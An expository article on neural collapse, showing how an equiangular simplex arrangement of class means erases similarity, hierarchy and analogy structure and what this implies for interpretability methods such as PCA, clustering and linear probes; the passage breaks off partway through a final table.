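# Equiangular collapse and semantic similarity in neural representations

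## Neural collapse and the simplex arrangement

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layer of a neural network classifier when training continues long after the network labels every training example correctly. The network's vectors for inputs of the same class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Mathematicians already knew the final arrangement as the simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. With four classes, the points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and the angles are measured from its centre.

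If every pair of classes is separated by the same angle, the class "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as from "truck". Yet interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network has learned by examining its internal vectors, regularly find that related things are close together and treat that closeness as information. How much these two findings conflict depends on what collapse is and when the theory predicts it.

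### Features, class means and classifier vectors

A classifier passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the labelling step is the input's feature, a vector h with d entries. In ResNets, a common family of image networks, d is typically 512 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 2,048 for ImageNet (1,000 classes), according to *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021). In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), the feature is the context embedding, the vector for the text so far.

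The network labels an input by scoring each of the K classes and outputting the one with the highest score. Each class c has a classifier vector w_c, which has d entries like the feature h, and a number b_c called the bias. Its score is ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c, where the inner product ⟨w_c, h⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The score is high when w_c and h point in the same direction. In a language model, each token is a class, and its classifier vector is called its output embedding.

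The class mean is the average feature vector of all training inputs with one label, minus the average over all classes. The subtraction matters because many networks end in an operation that sets negative numbers to zero, so their features have no negative coordinates. Without it, the angles between class means would mostly reflect this shared property.

### The four regularities

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL10 and ImageNet. They gave every class in a dataset the same number of examples, which meant cutting ImageNet to 600 images per class, and used no data augmentation. They trained for 300 passes over the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. They tried a range of learning rates, training 480 models in total, and kept the one with the best final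 test error for each combination of network and dataset.

Their interest lay in what they call the terminal phase of training. It begins when the network makes essentially no errors on its training set. The loss, which also penalises correct answers given with low confidence, is still above zero at that point and keeps falling. During this phase they tracked four trends:

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class shrink onto their class mean.
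- NC2, convergence to a simplex: the class means approach equal length and equal pairwise angles, with the angles as wide as equality permits.
- NC3, self-duality: the classifier vectors line up with the class means, up to an overall scale.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the network's decision comes to agree with the rule "pick the class whose mean is closest to this feature".

For NC2 they measured how much the class means varied in length, how much the cosines between pairs of means varied, and how far those cosines were from their value in a simplex. All three fell as training went on. For NC4 they measured the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed, and it fell too.

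The four properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best linear classifier on those features must satisfy NC3 and NC4. This is true both for squared loss and for the classifier that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches. What the geometry can express therefore depends mainly on NC2.

They also reported that test accuracy tends to improve during the terminal phase, though the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points and some networks got worse. DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet, for example, dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%. Collapse describes the training data, and a network can collapse without generalising well. When Zhu and colleagues trained ResNets with three different optimisation algorithms, all three runs collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably.

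### The simplex as a table of cosines

The cleanest definition of the arrangement uses a Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors in a set. Once the vectors have length 1, each entry is the cosine of an angle. For K class means in a simplex arrangement the table has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(K−1) everywhere else. For three classes:

| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
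| cat | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| dog | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| truck | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

A cosine of −1/2 is an angle of 120°, so the three vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With a fourth class, ship, every off-diagonal entry becomes −1/3, an angle of about 109.5°, and the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9, and with a thousand it is −1/999, an angle just over 90°. The table fixes the arrangement except for rotation and reflection, which change no angle or distance.

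The value −1/(K−1) follows from the fact that class means measured from their overall average add up to zero. If K unit vectors share one pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)c, and setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K−1). A squared length cannot be negative, so no set of K unit vectors can have a lower average pairwise cosine, and in that sense the simplex arrangement keeps the classes as far apart as possible.

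An easy way to build a simplex is to take one-hot vectors, in which each class has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, and subtract their average. For K = 3, the first vector becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Its inner product is 2/3 with itself and −1/3 with either of the others, and dividing the second number by the first gives the −1/2 in the table. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) prove more generally, in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, that centring any set of equally long, mutually perpendicular vectors yields a simplex. Labels are usually one-hot vectors, so the simplex is in effect the set of labels with their average subtracted.

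### Why the simplex is the cheapest arrangement

Real networks are hard to analyse because their features depend on the inputs through many nonlinear layers. In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed removing those layers. In their unconstrained features model, every training example has its own feature vector, which the optimiser can move anywhere. The justification is that modern networks have enough parameters to produce almost any features on their training set. However, the model leaves out the content of the inputs. It represents a photograph of a cat only by an index number and the label "cat", with no information about whether the cat looks more like a dog or a truck.

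Mixon and colleagues ran gradient descent with squared loss on a small problem with three classes, three examples per class and 15 dimensions, and the vectors approached a simplex. Without a penalty on vector length, however, the simplex was only one of many solutions with zero loss, and gradient descent got closer to it when it started closer to the origin.

Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which equals −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This probability is the exponential of the correct class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all scores, so the wrong classes affect the loss only through that sum. Swapping the scores of "dog" and "truck" for a cat photograph doesn't change the sum, so mistaking a cat for a dog gives the same loss as mistaking it for a truck.

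Symmetry alone would not guarantee a symmetric optimum. The rest of the argument comes from the shape of the exponential function, and Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, give a proof of about a page. Suppose each class has a single unit vector u_i that serves as both its feature and its classifier vector. (They show that the optimum has this form anyway.) The loss for class i is then

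log(1 + Σ exp(⟨u_j, u_i⟩ − 1)), summed over all wrong classes j.

The exponential is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, for a given total similarity to the wrong classes, the sum of exponentials is smallest when that similarity is spread evenly over those classes. Applying the inequality again shows that the total loss is smallest when the loss is equal across classes. The total is then lowest when the vectors add up to zero, and only the simplex meets all of these conditions.

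Arranging classes by meaning can give a higher total loss than the simplex. For example, a person would draw cat, dog and truck roughly with cat and dog 90° apart and truck opposite their midpoint, 135° from each. In this layout, the loss is 0.438 for cat, 0.438 for dog and 0.310 for truck, for a total of 1.185. In the simplex, the loss is 0.369 for each class, for a total of 1.107. The meaningful layout lowers the loss for truck, but raises the combined loss for cat and dog by more.

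If the vectors were not fixed at length 1, cross-entropy would keep falling as long as the scores kept growing, whatever the angles. Zhu and colleagues therefore analysed the version closest to ordinary practice, which adds to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the features, the classifier vectors and the biases. They proved that with balanced classes and d ≥ K, every global minimum is a simplex in which all features of a class coincide with a scaled copy of its classifier vector. With d > K, every stationary point that isn't a global minimum has a downhill direction, so there are no false minima in which training could get stuck.

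Papyan and colleagues reached the same shape using information theory. They asked which K signals of limited strength a receiver can best tell apart when random noise is vanishingly small, and the simplex is the unique answer. In that problem, too, mistaking any signal for any other is equally bad.

### How well the theory fits real networks

The obvious worry is that the analysis ignores the inputs and treats features as free variables. Zhu and colleagues tested this simplification by giving every CIFAR-10 image a random label. Networks wide enough to memorise these labels still collapsed, and wider networks collapsed more. This supports the simplification, but it is weaker evidence that labels override similarity. Each randomly labelled class contains the same mixture of cats, trucks and frogs, so no classes are especially similar and equal angles would be unsurprising on any theory. The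 runs with true labels are a more direct test, since cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Zhu and colleagues also fixed the classifier vectors in a simplex before training, and this did not reduce accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that training a very deep ResNet or transformer (the architecture behind current language models) reduces to an unconstrained features model. The best solutions are approximately collapsed, and they get closer to full collapse as depth grows. The theorem covers only these best solutions, which a finite training run may not reach.

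Ordinary training moves towards the simplex but does not always reach it. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of the class means, which is roughly the number of directions over which their variation spreads evenly. A simplex of K classes has an effective rank of K−1. Standard cross-entropy training reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. They attribute the shortfall to vector lengths. When the penalty on length applies only to the classifier, the optimiser can shrink the classifier vectors and inflate the features, which lowers the loss without improving the angles. Two losses they designed, which hold all vectors at length 1, reached 99.0 out of 99, so the simplex is attainable with a hundred classes. Papyan and colleagues had reported convergence as a trend, which is compatible with a gap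 of this size.

### The conditions for collapse

A simplex of K class vectors spans K−1 dimensions, so a d-dimensional feature space can hold one only if there are at most d+1 classes. Lu and Steinerberger show that as the number of classes grows with d fixed, the optimal vectors spread uniformly over the sphere.

Classes must also be balanced. The proofs above weight each class equally. With unequal counts, frequent classes contribute more terms to the loss, which breaks the symmetry the proofs rely on. Koromilas and colleagues note that imbalance distorts the simplex and slows convergence.

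Every input needs one unambiguous label. If the same input occurs in the training set under two labels, no feature can bring the loss to zero on both, and the resulting compromise links the two classes. The label need not be one-hot. Koromilas and colleagues count label smoothing, which spreads a small share of the target probability evenly over all classes, among the variants of cross-entropy whose optimum is collapsed. Smoothed labels still treat all wrong classes alike. Other encodings can change the outcome. For squared loss and balanced classes, Massion and colleagues show that NC1 holds under any encoding, but NC3 fails under some.

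Finally, training has to continue well past zero error, towards zero loss, with some control on the lengths of the vectors. Ten-class image benchmarks easily meet all of these conditions, but language models violate several of them.

### The conflict as an argument

Papyan and colleagues counted the symmetry as a virtue: a collapsed classifier has "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes than any other two". Zhu and colleagues were less comfortable with it. They observed that much of the craft of training deep networks consists in preserving distances from layer to layer, whereas collapse "neglects intrinsic data structures" at the end, and they suggested that resolving the tension might require a different loss. For interpretability the difficulty takes the form of six claims, each of which has something in its favour:

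1. The labels alone fix the geometry of the class means, and the content of the inputs has no influence on it.
2. Training reaches the optimum of the loss.
3. The networks in question meet the conditions for collapse.
4. Under those conditions the optimum is the simplex arrangement.
5. A simplex arrangement carries no relations between classes, whether of similarity, hierarchy or analogy.
6. Interpretability research needs those relations to be present in the representations it reads.

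Premises 1 to 4 imply that the class means of a trained network form a simplex. With premise 5, they also imply that the relations are missing from the class means, but premise 6 requires these relations and researchers report finding them. So at least one premise must be false, or true only of something narrower than the argument needs, such as the last layer alone, or the class means but not the individual features around them.

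## Similarity and hierarchy in an equiangular arrangement

Premise 5 can be checked by calculation, because it concerns only the simplex and not the network that produced it. For similarity and hierarchy it is exactly true: the distances and angles of a simplex contain no information about which classes are alike or which belong together. (Analogies and probes also use directions in the space, which makes them a separate question.)

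### Neighbours and relabelling

If two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2c. In a simplex of K classes, c is −1/(K−1) for every pair, so every squared distance is 2K/(K−1). With ten classes, each class mean is 1.49 from each of the other nine, so all nine tie as its nearest neighbour.

More generally, nothing computed from the distances and angles between the points can depend on what their labels mean. Swapping the names "dog" and "truck" leaves the table of cosines unchanged, because all its off-diagonal entries are equal. The swap is therefore equivalent to a reflection that exchanges the two points and leaves the rest in place. Any other way of assigning the K names to the K points is likewise equivalent to a rotation or reflection, so scrambled labels give the same results as the true ones.

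In a trained network the cosines are never exactly equal, so software can rank the neighbours however small the differences are. Those differences may reflect semantic similarity. But the ranking is the same whether the cosines are 0.2 and −0.6 or −0.3333 and −0.3334, so it doesn't show how close the network is to a simplex.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of points varies most. Each axis has an eigenvalue, which is the variance along it. For class means, the nonzero eigenvalues are those of the Gram matrix divided by K. The Gram matrix of a simplex with unit vectors is

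K/(K−1) · (I − J/K),

where I is the identity matrix and J has a 1 in every position. This matrix sends the all-ones vector to zero and multiplies any vector whose entries add up to zero by K/(K−1). There are K−1 independent vectors of that sort, so PCA finds K−1 equal eigenvalues, each accounting for 1/(K−1) of the variance.

An axis separating animals from vehicles therefore carries no more variance than any other axis in the span of the class means. PCA software still returns a first component, but rounding errors determine which one. A two-dimensional plot of K class means shows 2/(K−1) of their variance, which is 22% for ten classes and 0.2% for a thousand. Papyan and colleagues consider this equal variance an advantage, because matrices with equal singular values (the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues) do not amplify noise.

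Studies of language models rely on the eigenvalues being unequal. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses singular values to rank concepts by their importance for telling words and contexts apart, then combines the leading concepts into progressively finer categories. The first two concepts are enough to pick out verbs. In a simplex, the nonzero singular values are equal, so they would give no order for combining the concepts.

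In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive a similar ordering for a taxonomy. They assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For a small tree of organisms, the second component separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. These two splits have equal eigenvalues in the theory, so PCA can return any rotated mixture of them. In a simplex, the same ambiguity affects all K−1 axes.

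### Clustering

Agglomerative clustering is the usual way to extract a hierarchy from distances. It starts with each class in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The height of each merge in the resulting tree is the distance between the two clusters. Common versions define this as the smallest, largest or average distance between their members. In a simplex all of these distances are equal, so every merge happens at the same height and the tree has a single level.

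Ward's method merges the pair of clusters that adds least to the total squared distance of points from their cluster centres. It also gives no basis for choosing between merges, since in a simplex of unit vectors every possible merge, at every stage, adds exactly K/(K−1). Most programs will still draw a tree with two-way branches, but the order of the branches depends on how the program breaks ties.

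### The between-group share

A researcher who already has a taxonomy can ask more directly how much of the variation between class means lies between the taxonomy's groups. This between-group share, α, is the variance of the group centres divided by the variance of the class means. It is 0 if all group centres coincide and 1 if the class means within each group coincide.

Take K classes in G groups of M, with class means of length 1 in a simplex. The centre of a group is the average of M vectors whose pairwise cosine is −1/(K−1), so its squared length is

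(1/M) · (1 − (M−1)/(K−1)) = (K−M)/(M(K−1)) = (G−1)/(K−1).

The last step uses K = GM. The class means have an average squared length of 1, so this is also α. The result doesn't depend on which classes are grouped together. For cat, dog, oak and fern, dividing them into animals and plants gives α = 1/3, and so does putting cat with oak and dog with fern. The formula also holds for groups of unequal size, as long as every class has the same weight. K-means clustering minimizes the variation within G groups, so all divisions of a simplex into G groups are equally good by its criterion.

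However the classes are divided into G equal groups, the group centres also form a simplex, with cosine −1/(G−1). *Hypernym Bias* (2025) applies the standard tests of collapse to superclasses of ImageNet classes, using superclass means and averaged classifier vectors. In a fully collapsed network, random groups of classes would pass the simplex test just as well as real superclasses.

### The nested simplex

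It helps to have an arrangement that does encode a hierarchy and is otherwise as symmetric as possible. In a nested simplex, each class vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first has squared length α and points towards the centre of the class's group, and these centres form a simplex of G vectors. The second has squared length 1−α and separates the class from the others in its group. Within each group these second parts form a simplex of M vectors, in dimensions that no other group uses. The cosines follow directly:

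- Two classes in the same group: α − (1−α)/(M−1).
- Two classes in different groups: −α/(G−1).

Setting α to (G−1)/(K−1) makes the within-group and between-group cosines both equal to −1/(K−1), which gives the plain simplex. Members of a group are closer to each other than to outsiders when α is above that value, and further apart when it is below. The arrangement needs (G−1) + G(M−1) = K−1 dimensions, the same number as the simplex, so encoding one level of hierarchy requires no extra dimensions.

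With cat and dog in one group and oak and fern in the other, the cosines are 2α−1 within a group and −α across groups. At α = 1/3 all of them are −1/3, and the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Raising α to 0.6 stretches the tetrahedron along the line from plants to animals:

| | Plain simplex (α = 1/3) | Nested simplex (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, cat and dog | −1/3 | 0.2 |
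| Cosine, cat and oak | −1/3 | −0.6 |
| Distance, cat and dog | 1.63 | 1.26 |
| Distance, cat and oak | 1.63 | 1.79 |
| Variance along the principal axes | 33%, 33%, 33% | 60%, 20%, 20% |

Every method that failed on the simplex now works. The nearest neighbour of cat is dog, the first principal component separates animals from plants, and clustering joins the members of each pair at a height of 1.26 and the two pairs at 1.79. As with the meaningful layout of cat, dog and truck, the loss is slightly higher, at 0.617 per class compared with 0.583 for the plain simplex.

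### Comparing a taxonomy with random groupings

In the nested simplex with α = 0.6, grouping cat with oak and dog with fern gives a between-group share of 0.2, and so does grouping cat with fern and dog with oak. The average over the three possible groupings is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 1/3, the same as for a simplex.

The average share for random groups is (G−1)/(K−1) in any arrangement. This is because class means add up to zero, which makes the average inner product between different classes −1/(K−1) times their average squared length, and random groups sample all pairs of classes evenly. In the simplex, every grouping has this share, while in other arrangements some groupings are above it and others below.

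That suggests a test for real networks, which is to compute α for the taxonomy and then recompute it for many random shuffles of the class names. If the taxonomy's share is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the distances follow the taxonomy. The gap between the taxonomy's share and (G−1)/(K−1) measures how far the network departs from collapse. Both results are useful because a nearly collapsed network could have a higher share than every shuffle, but by a negligible margin. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, so its baseline is 19/99, or about 0.19. Koromilas and colleagues found that ordinary training leaves CIFAR-100 networks well short of a simplex, so a real taxonomy could exceed that baseline.

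Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) use a measure closely related to α in *Structure Before Collapse*. They divide the variation within semantic groups by the variation between them, then divide this ratio by its value in a simplex. They warn that the measure is unreliable for comparing networks of different widths, because squeezing vectors into few dimensions can tighten groups without organising them by meaning. Shuffling names within a single network partly solves this problem, since the average share of random groupings is the same in any number of dimensions. But random groupings vary more around that average in fewer dimensions, so a high α is weaker evidence there.

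### Simplices made of nonsense

A dispute about the language model Gemma shows why the random baseline is necessary. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argued that language models represent categories as simplices and place different levels of a hierarchy at right angles. In their account, more complex concepts are combinations of simplices, much like the nested simplex. They use "simplex" in the general sense of K points that span K−1 dimensions, so the sides need not be equal. They tested this on 957 concepts from WordNet.

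Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on invented categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, including one that began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories also formed simplices and passed the right-angle test. So did categories in a matrix of random, untrained output embeddings. Joy and sadness were also at right angles, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

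Their explanation starts from six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", the other three are "rubes", and a is the only "lant". Each concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors instead, which gives the right direction but the wrong length for this test.) The inner product of "blegg" with either "lant" or itself is 1/3, so the difference between "lant" and "blegg" is perpendicular to "blegg". Park and colleagues predict this relation between a subcategory and its parent. But the words here are meaningless, and any other grouping of the tokens would give the same result. In a simplex too, however the classes are grouped, the difference between a class's vector and the centre of its group is perpendicular to that centre.

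Part of the problem is a preprocessing step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening turns any K class means that span K−1 dimensions into an exact simplex. It would reduce α for the nested simplex above from 0.6 to 1/3 and erase the difference between animals and plants. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so whitening its whole vocabulary cannot produce an exact simplex. Golechha and colleagues argue that it still makes most vectors nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in high dimensions tend to be.

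What a positive result means depends on the baseline. Nava and Wyart repeat the right-angle test and compare each concept's true parent with a randomly chosen one. The true parents do much better, but bleggs would also pass this test, since using "rube" as the false parent of "lant" gives a cosine of −1/2 instead of 0. Their test of principal components uses a stricter baseline, in which they shuffle words among vectors. They sample up to 5,000 small trees for each root word and find that Gemma's leading components match the predicted splits substantially better than the shuffled ones do, with or without whitening. Shuffling changes nothing in a simplex, so this result rules out a simplex for those words.

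Informal evidence also suggests that the size of the separation, rather than its shape, distinguishes real categories from nonsense. A reader commenting on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, drew random sets of tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. These sets also formed simplices, but closer to the centre than the animal categories did. Slightly positive cosines between animal words would explain the difference. The average of 100 perpendicular unit vectors has a squared length of 0.01, and raising their average cosine to 0.01 nearly doubles it.

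The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent languages. It reports that three Germanic languages form a triangle and four a tetrahedron, roughly perpendicular to the direction for the Germanic family. But any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. The distances are more informative, because more similar languages within a family appear to lie closer together, which would not happen if the languages were equiangular.

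### Methods that depend on similarity, and where the result applies

Neighbour lists, clustering and PCA plots all fail on a simplex for the reasons above. Similarity matrices can also mislead, but less obviously. Researchers often build one matrix of similarities between inputs from a network's vectors and another from the inputs' known attributes, then compute the correlation between the two. Zhao and colleagues did this for small transformers trained on an artificial language with eight labels, each combining one of two colours with one of four shapes. The expected similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share.

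A perfectly collapsed network would seem to do well on this comparison. Of all pairs of inputs, one in eight have the same label and share both attributes, four in eight share one, and three in eight share none. In a collapsed network, pairs with the same label have one similarity value and all other pairs have a lower one. The correlation between the two tables is 5/7 (about 0.71), even though the network represents all pairs of different labels as equally similar. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by repeating the analysis using only pairs with different labels. In an exact simplex, those pairs all have the same similarity, so the correlation is undefined. If the network is only close to a simplex, the correlation can still be high because it ignores the size of the differences.

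A collapsed network may still retain some information about similarity. The derivations concern only the class means in the last layer and the classifier vectors that align with them. They do not cover differences between inputs of the same class, such as a photograph of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog. They also do not cover a language model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, unless the model uses the same table for input and output.

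They also don't cover earlier layers, where much interpretability research takes place. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examined directions extracted by sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many interpretable parts. Directions that tend to be active together also clustered in space, far more than chance would predict. The eigenvalues followed a power law, with a few axes carrying much more variance than the rest, and they declined most steeply in the middle layers.

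## Analogies, concept directions and probes in an equiangular arrangement

Researchers also look for meaningful directions in a network's vectors, such as a gender direction that separates "queen" from "king" and "woman" from "man". As Zhao and Thrampoulidis note, word analogies and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's vectors) both rely on the idea that concepts correspond to directions. A simplex has K−1 mutually perpendicular directions, but a direction computed from some of its classes carries no information about the rest.

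### Analogies as parallelograms

The best-known example comes from word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) report that the nearest word to king − man + woman is "queen". The four words form an approximate parallelogram, so the step from "man" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that Madrid − Spain + France is closest to "Paris".

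To measure how common such parallelograms are, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions covering 14 relations, including capitals, currencies, plurals and verb tenses. An answer counted as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. Their 640-dimensional skip-gram model correctly answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones.

However, the search for the nearest word skips the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction and found that the nearest word was the starting word in 93% of his questions and the added word in 5%. In "man is to woman as king is to what?", the starting word is "king" and the added word is "woman". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on the 2013 questions fell from 74%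 to 21% when they allowed the question words as answers. They also showed how the restriction can create apparent bias. "He is to doctor as she is to what?" gives "nurse" under the usual rule, which forbids "doctor", and "doctor" without it.

Even with the restriction, a correct answer may not require a parallelogram. Linzen solved 70% of the plural questions by simply returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word, because "banana" is already close to "bananas". Moving in the opposite direction from the one the analogy calls for still solved 45%. Over all relations, though, the full method got 60% right in one set of vectors, 36 percentage points more than the nearest-neighbour shortcut. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) adds that failing the unrestricted test doesn't prove that the steps are unrelated, because they may be consistent but too short to move the result away from the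 starting word. Comparing the steps directly therefore makes more sense.

### Where the parallelograms come from

Word2vec is not explicitly trained to complete analogies. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proved how they arise in embeddings that factorise pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. But in practice, embeddings have far too few dimensions to reproduce the whole PMI table. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derived what a model closely related to word2vec learns instead.

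They replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial approximation. With suitable weights on the word pairs, minimising it means fitting the inner products of the word vectors to a table with entries

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

Here P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if words occurred independently. An entry is 0 for unrelated words, −2 for words that never occur together, and close to 2 for words that occur together far more often than by chance. The best fit in d dimensions uses the d leading eigenvectors of this table. When training starts from small random vectors, the model learns these eigenvectors one at a time, beginning with the one that has the largest eigenvalue.

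Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion words of Wikipedia. The first three components corresponded to biography, government and geography. The simplified model solved 65.1% of the analogies (with question words excluded), compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 8.4% for a direct least-squares fit to PMI. The PMI fit does badly because the logarithm diverges for word pairs that almost never occur together, and the fit wastes capacity on them.

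In this account, an analogy works when the word pairs in a relation differ in the same way along a few leading eigenvectors. To test this, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs, such as "went" and "going", for each relation and computed each pair's difference vector. If these vectors were identical, their Gram matrix would have one nonzero eigenvalue, and if they were unrelated, it would have many of similar size. The actual matrices had a spread of eigenvalues typical of random noise, plus one much larger eigenvalue that mostly reflected the average difference. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average nonzero one roughly predicted how well the model solved analogies of that type. As the number of dimensions increased, the ratio rose, then fell because the later eigenvectors contributed mostly noise.

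*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and Karkada, 2025) derives the parallelograms from a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. The model also explains an odd earlier observation that the analogy survives after researchers remove all word pairs with that relation, such as king and queen, from the corpus. The shared direction must therefore come from how these words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary, and next-word statistics could produce such directions in language models.

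### The analogy test on a simplex

The analogy parallelogram needs only two attributes. With royalty on the first axis and gender on the second, king is at (1, −1), queen at (1, 1), man at (−1, −1) and woman at (−1, 1). These points form a square, and king − man + woman is exactly (1, 1), the position of queen. If the four words are instead the classes of a simplex, they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The edges man–woman and king–queen, which were parallel in the square, are opposite edges of the tetrahedron and therefore perpendicular.

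The same is true for any number of classes. Write ε for 1/(K−1), so that each class vector has inner product 1 with itself and −ε with every other. For four distinct classes a, b, c and d,

(a − b)·(c − d) = a·c − a·d − b·c + b·d = −ε + ε + ε − ε = 0.

No two pairs of different classes share a direction, whether or not they share a relation. The scores in the analogy test, which are the inner products with a − b + c, are as follows:

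| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| a (king) | 1 |
| c (woman) | 1 |
| b (man) | −1 − 2ε |
| d (queen), or any other class | −ε |

All the class vectors have length 1, so cosine similarity gives the same ranking. "King" and "woman" tie for first place unless the usual restriction is applied. When it is, "queen" ties with every other remaining word, and a random pick from a vocabulary of 10,000 would be right about 0.01% of the time.

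Real embeddings also fail the unrestricted test, but differently. "Man" and "woman" are similar, so their vectors differ little, and adding that difference to "king" gives a point still near "king". That would explain why Linzen found that the nearest neighbor was the starting word much more often than the added word, whereas in a simplex both words would be equally near.

Like a neighbour ranking, the standard test doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so high accuracy doesn't show that embeddings are far from a simplex. The eigenvalue ratio that Karkada and colleagues use is more informative. For pairs with no words in common, a simplex gives difference vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, so all eigenvalues are equal and the ratio is 1, its lowest possible value. They also measured how much of the largest eigenvalue the average difference accounts for, and found values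 above 0.9 for every relation. A simplex would score the maximum, 1, on this second measure because its eigenvalues are all equal.

In a simplex, the differences a − b and a − c, which share the word a, have a cosine of 1/2 whatever the words mean. The analogy questions include pairs of cities and their US states, and several cities can share a state, so averaging over all pairs could produce an apparent "state" direction where none exists. Comparing only pairs with no word in common avoids this.

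### Probes can fit any grouping

A linear probe assigns each vector h a score w·h + b and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and chooses w and b to fit known labels, such as whether each input is an animal. The simplest choice of w is a concept direction, the average vector of the "yes" classes minus the average of the "no" classes.

On a simplex, a probe can fit any labels at all. Suppose the researcher wants class i, with vector u_i, to get the score t_i. The solution is

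w = (K−1)/K · Σ t_j u_j, with b equal to the average of all the targets t_j.

Substituting the inner products gives w·u_i + b = t_i exactly for every class. There are 1,024 ways to assign yes-or-no labels to ten classes, and a linear probe can reproduce any of them. One labeling might separate animals from vehicles, and another might separate an arbitrary group, such as cat, truck and frog, from the rest.

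Probes can fit any grouping of the classes because the vertices of a simplex are affinely independent, which means that no vertex is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. This also rules out exact analogies between the vertices, since an analogy such as queen = king − man + woman is a sum of this kind, with weights 1, −1 and 1. Equal angles aren't necessary for affine independence. The vertices of a nested simplex are also affinely independent, so probes can fit any grouping of its classes too.

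The margin, or distance from the classes to the probe's decision boundary, is also uninformative on a simplex. For any split of the classes into two equal halves, the best boundary is 1/√(K−1) from every class, or 1/3 with ten classes. Testing the probe on new photographs from the same classes doesn't solve the problem, since features that have collapsed onto the class means identify only a photograph's class.

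### Testing on held-out classes

A better test leaves some classes out when fitting the probe. The network has learned these classes, but the probe has never seen them. If the researcher fits the probe by gradient descent from zero, or penalises the size of w, then w is a weighted sum Σ α_i u_i of the classes used for fitting. Its inner product with any held-out class is −ε Σ α_i, which is the same for all of them. The probe therefore gives every held-out class the same answer, and if half of them are animals, it gets half right. (Random starting weights would add some variation, but it would have nothing to do with the labels.)

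The earlier example of two animals and two plants shows the difference. Take a concept direction fitted only on cat and oak, w = cat − oak, with b = 0:

| Class | Plain simplex (α = 1/3) | Nested simplex (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| cat (fitted) | 1.33 | 1.6 |
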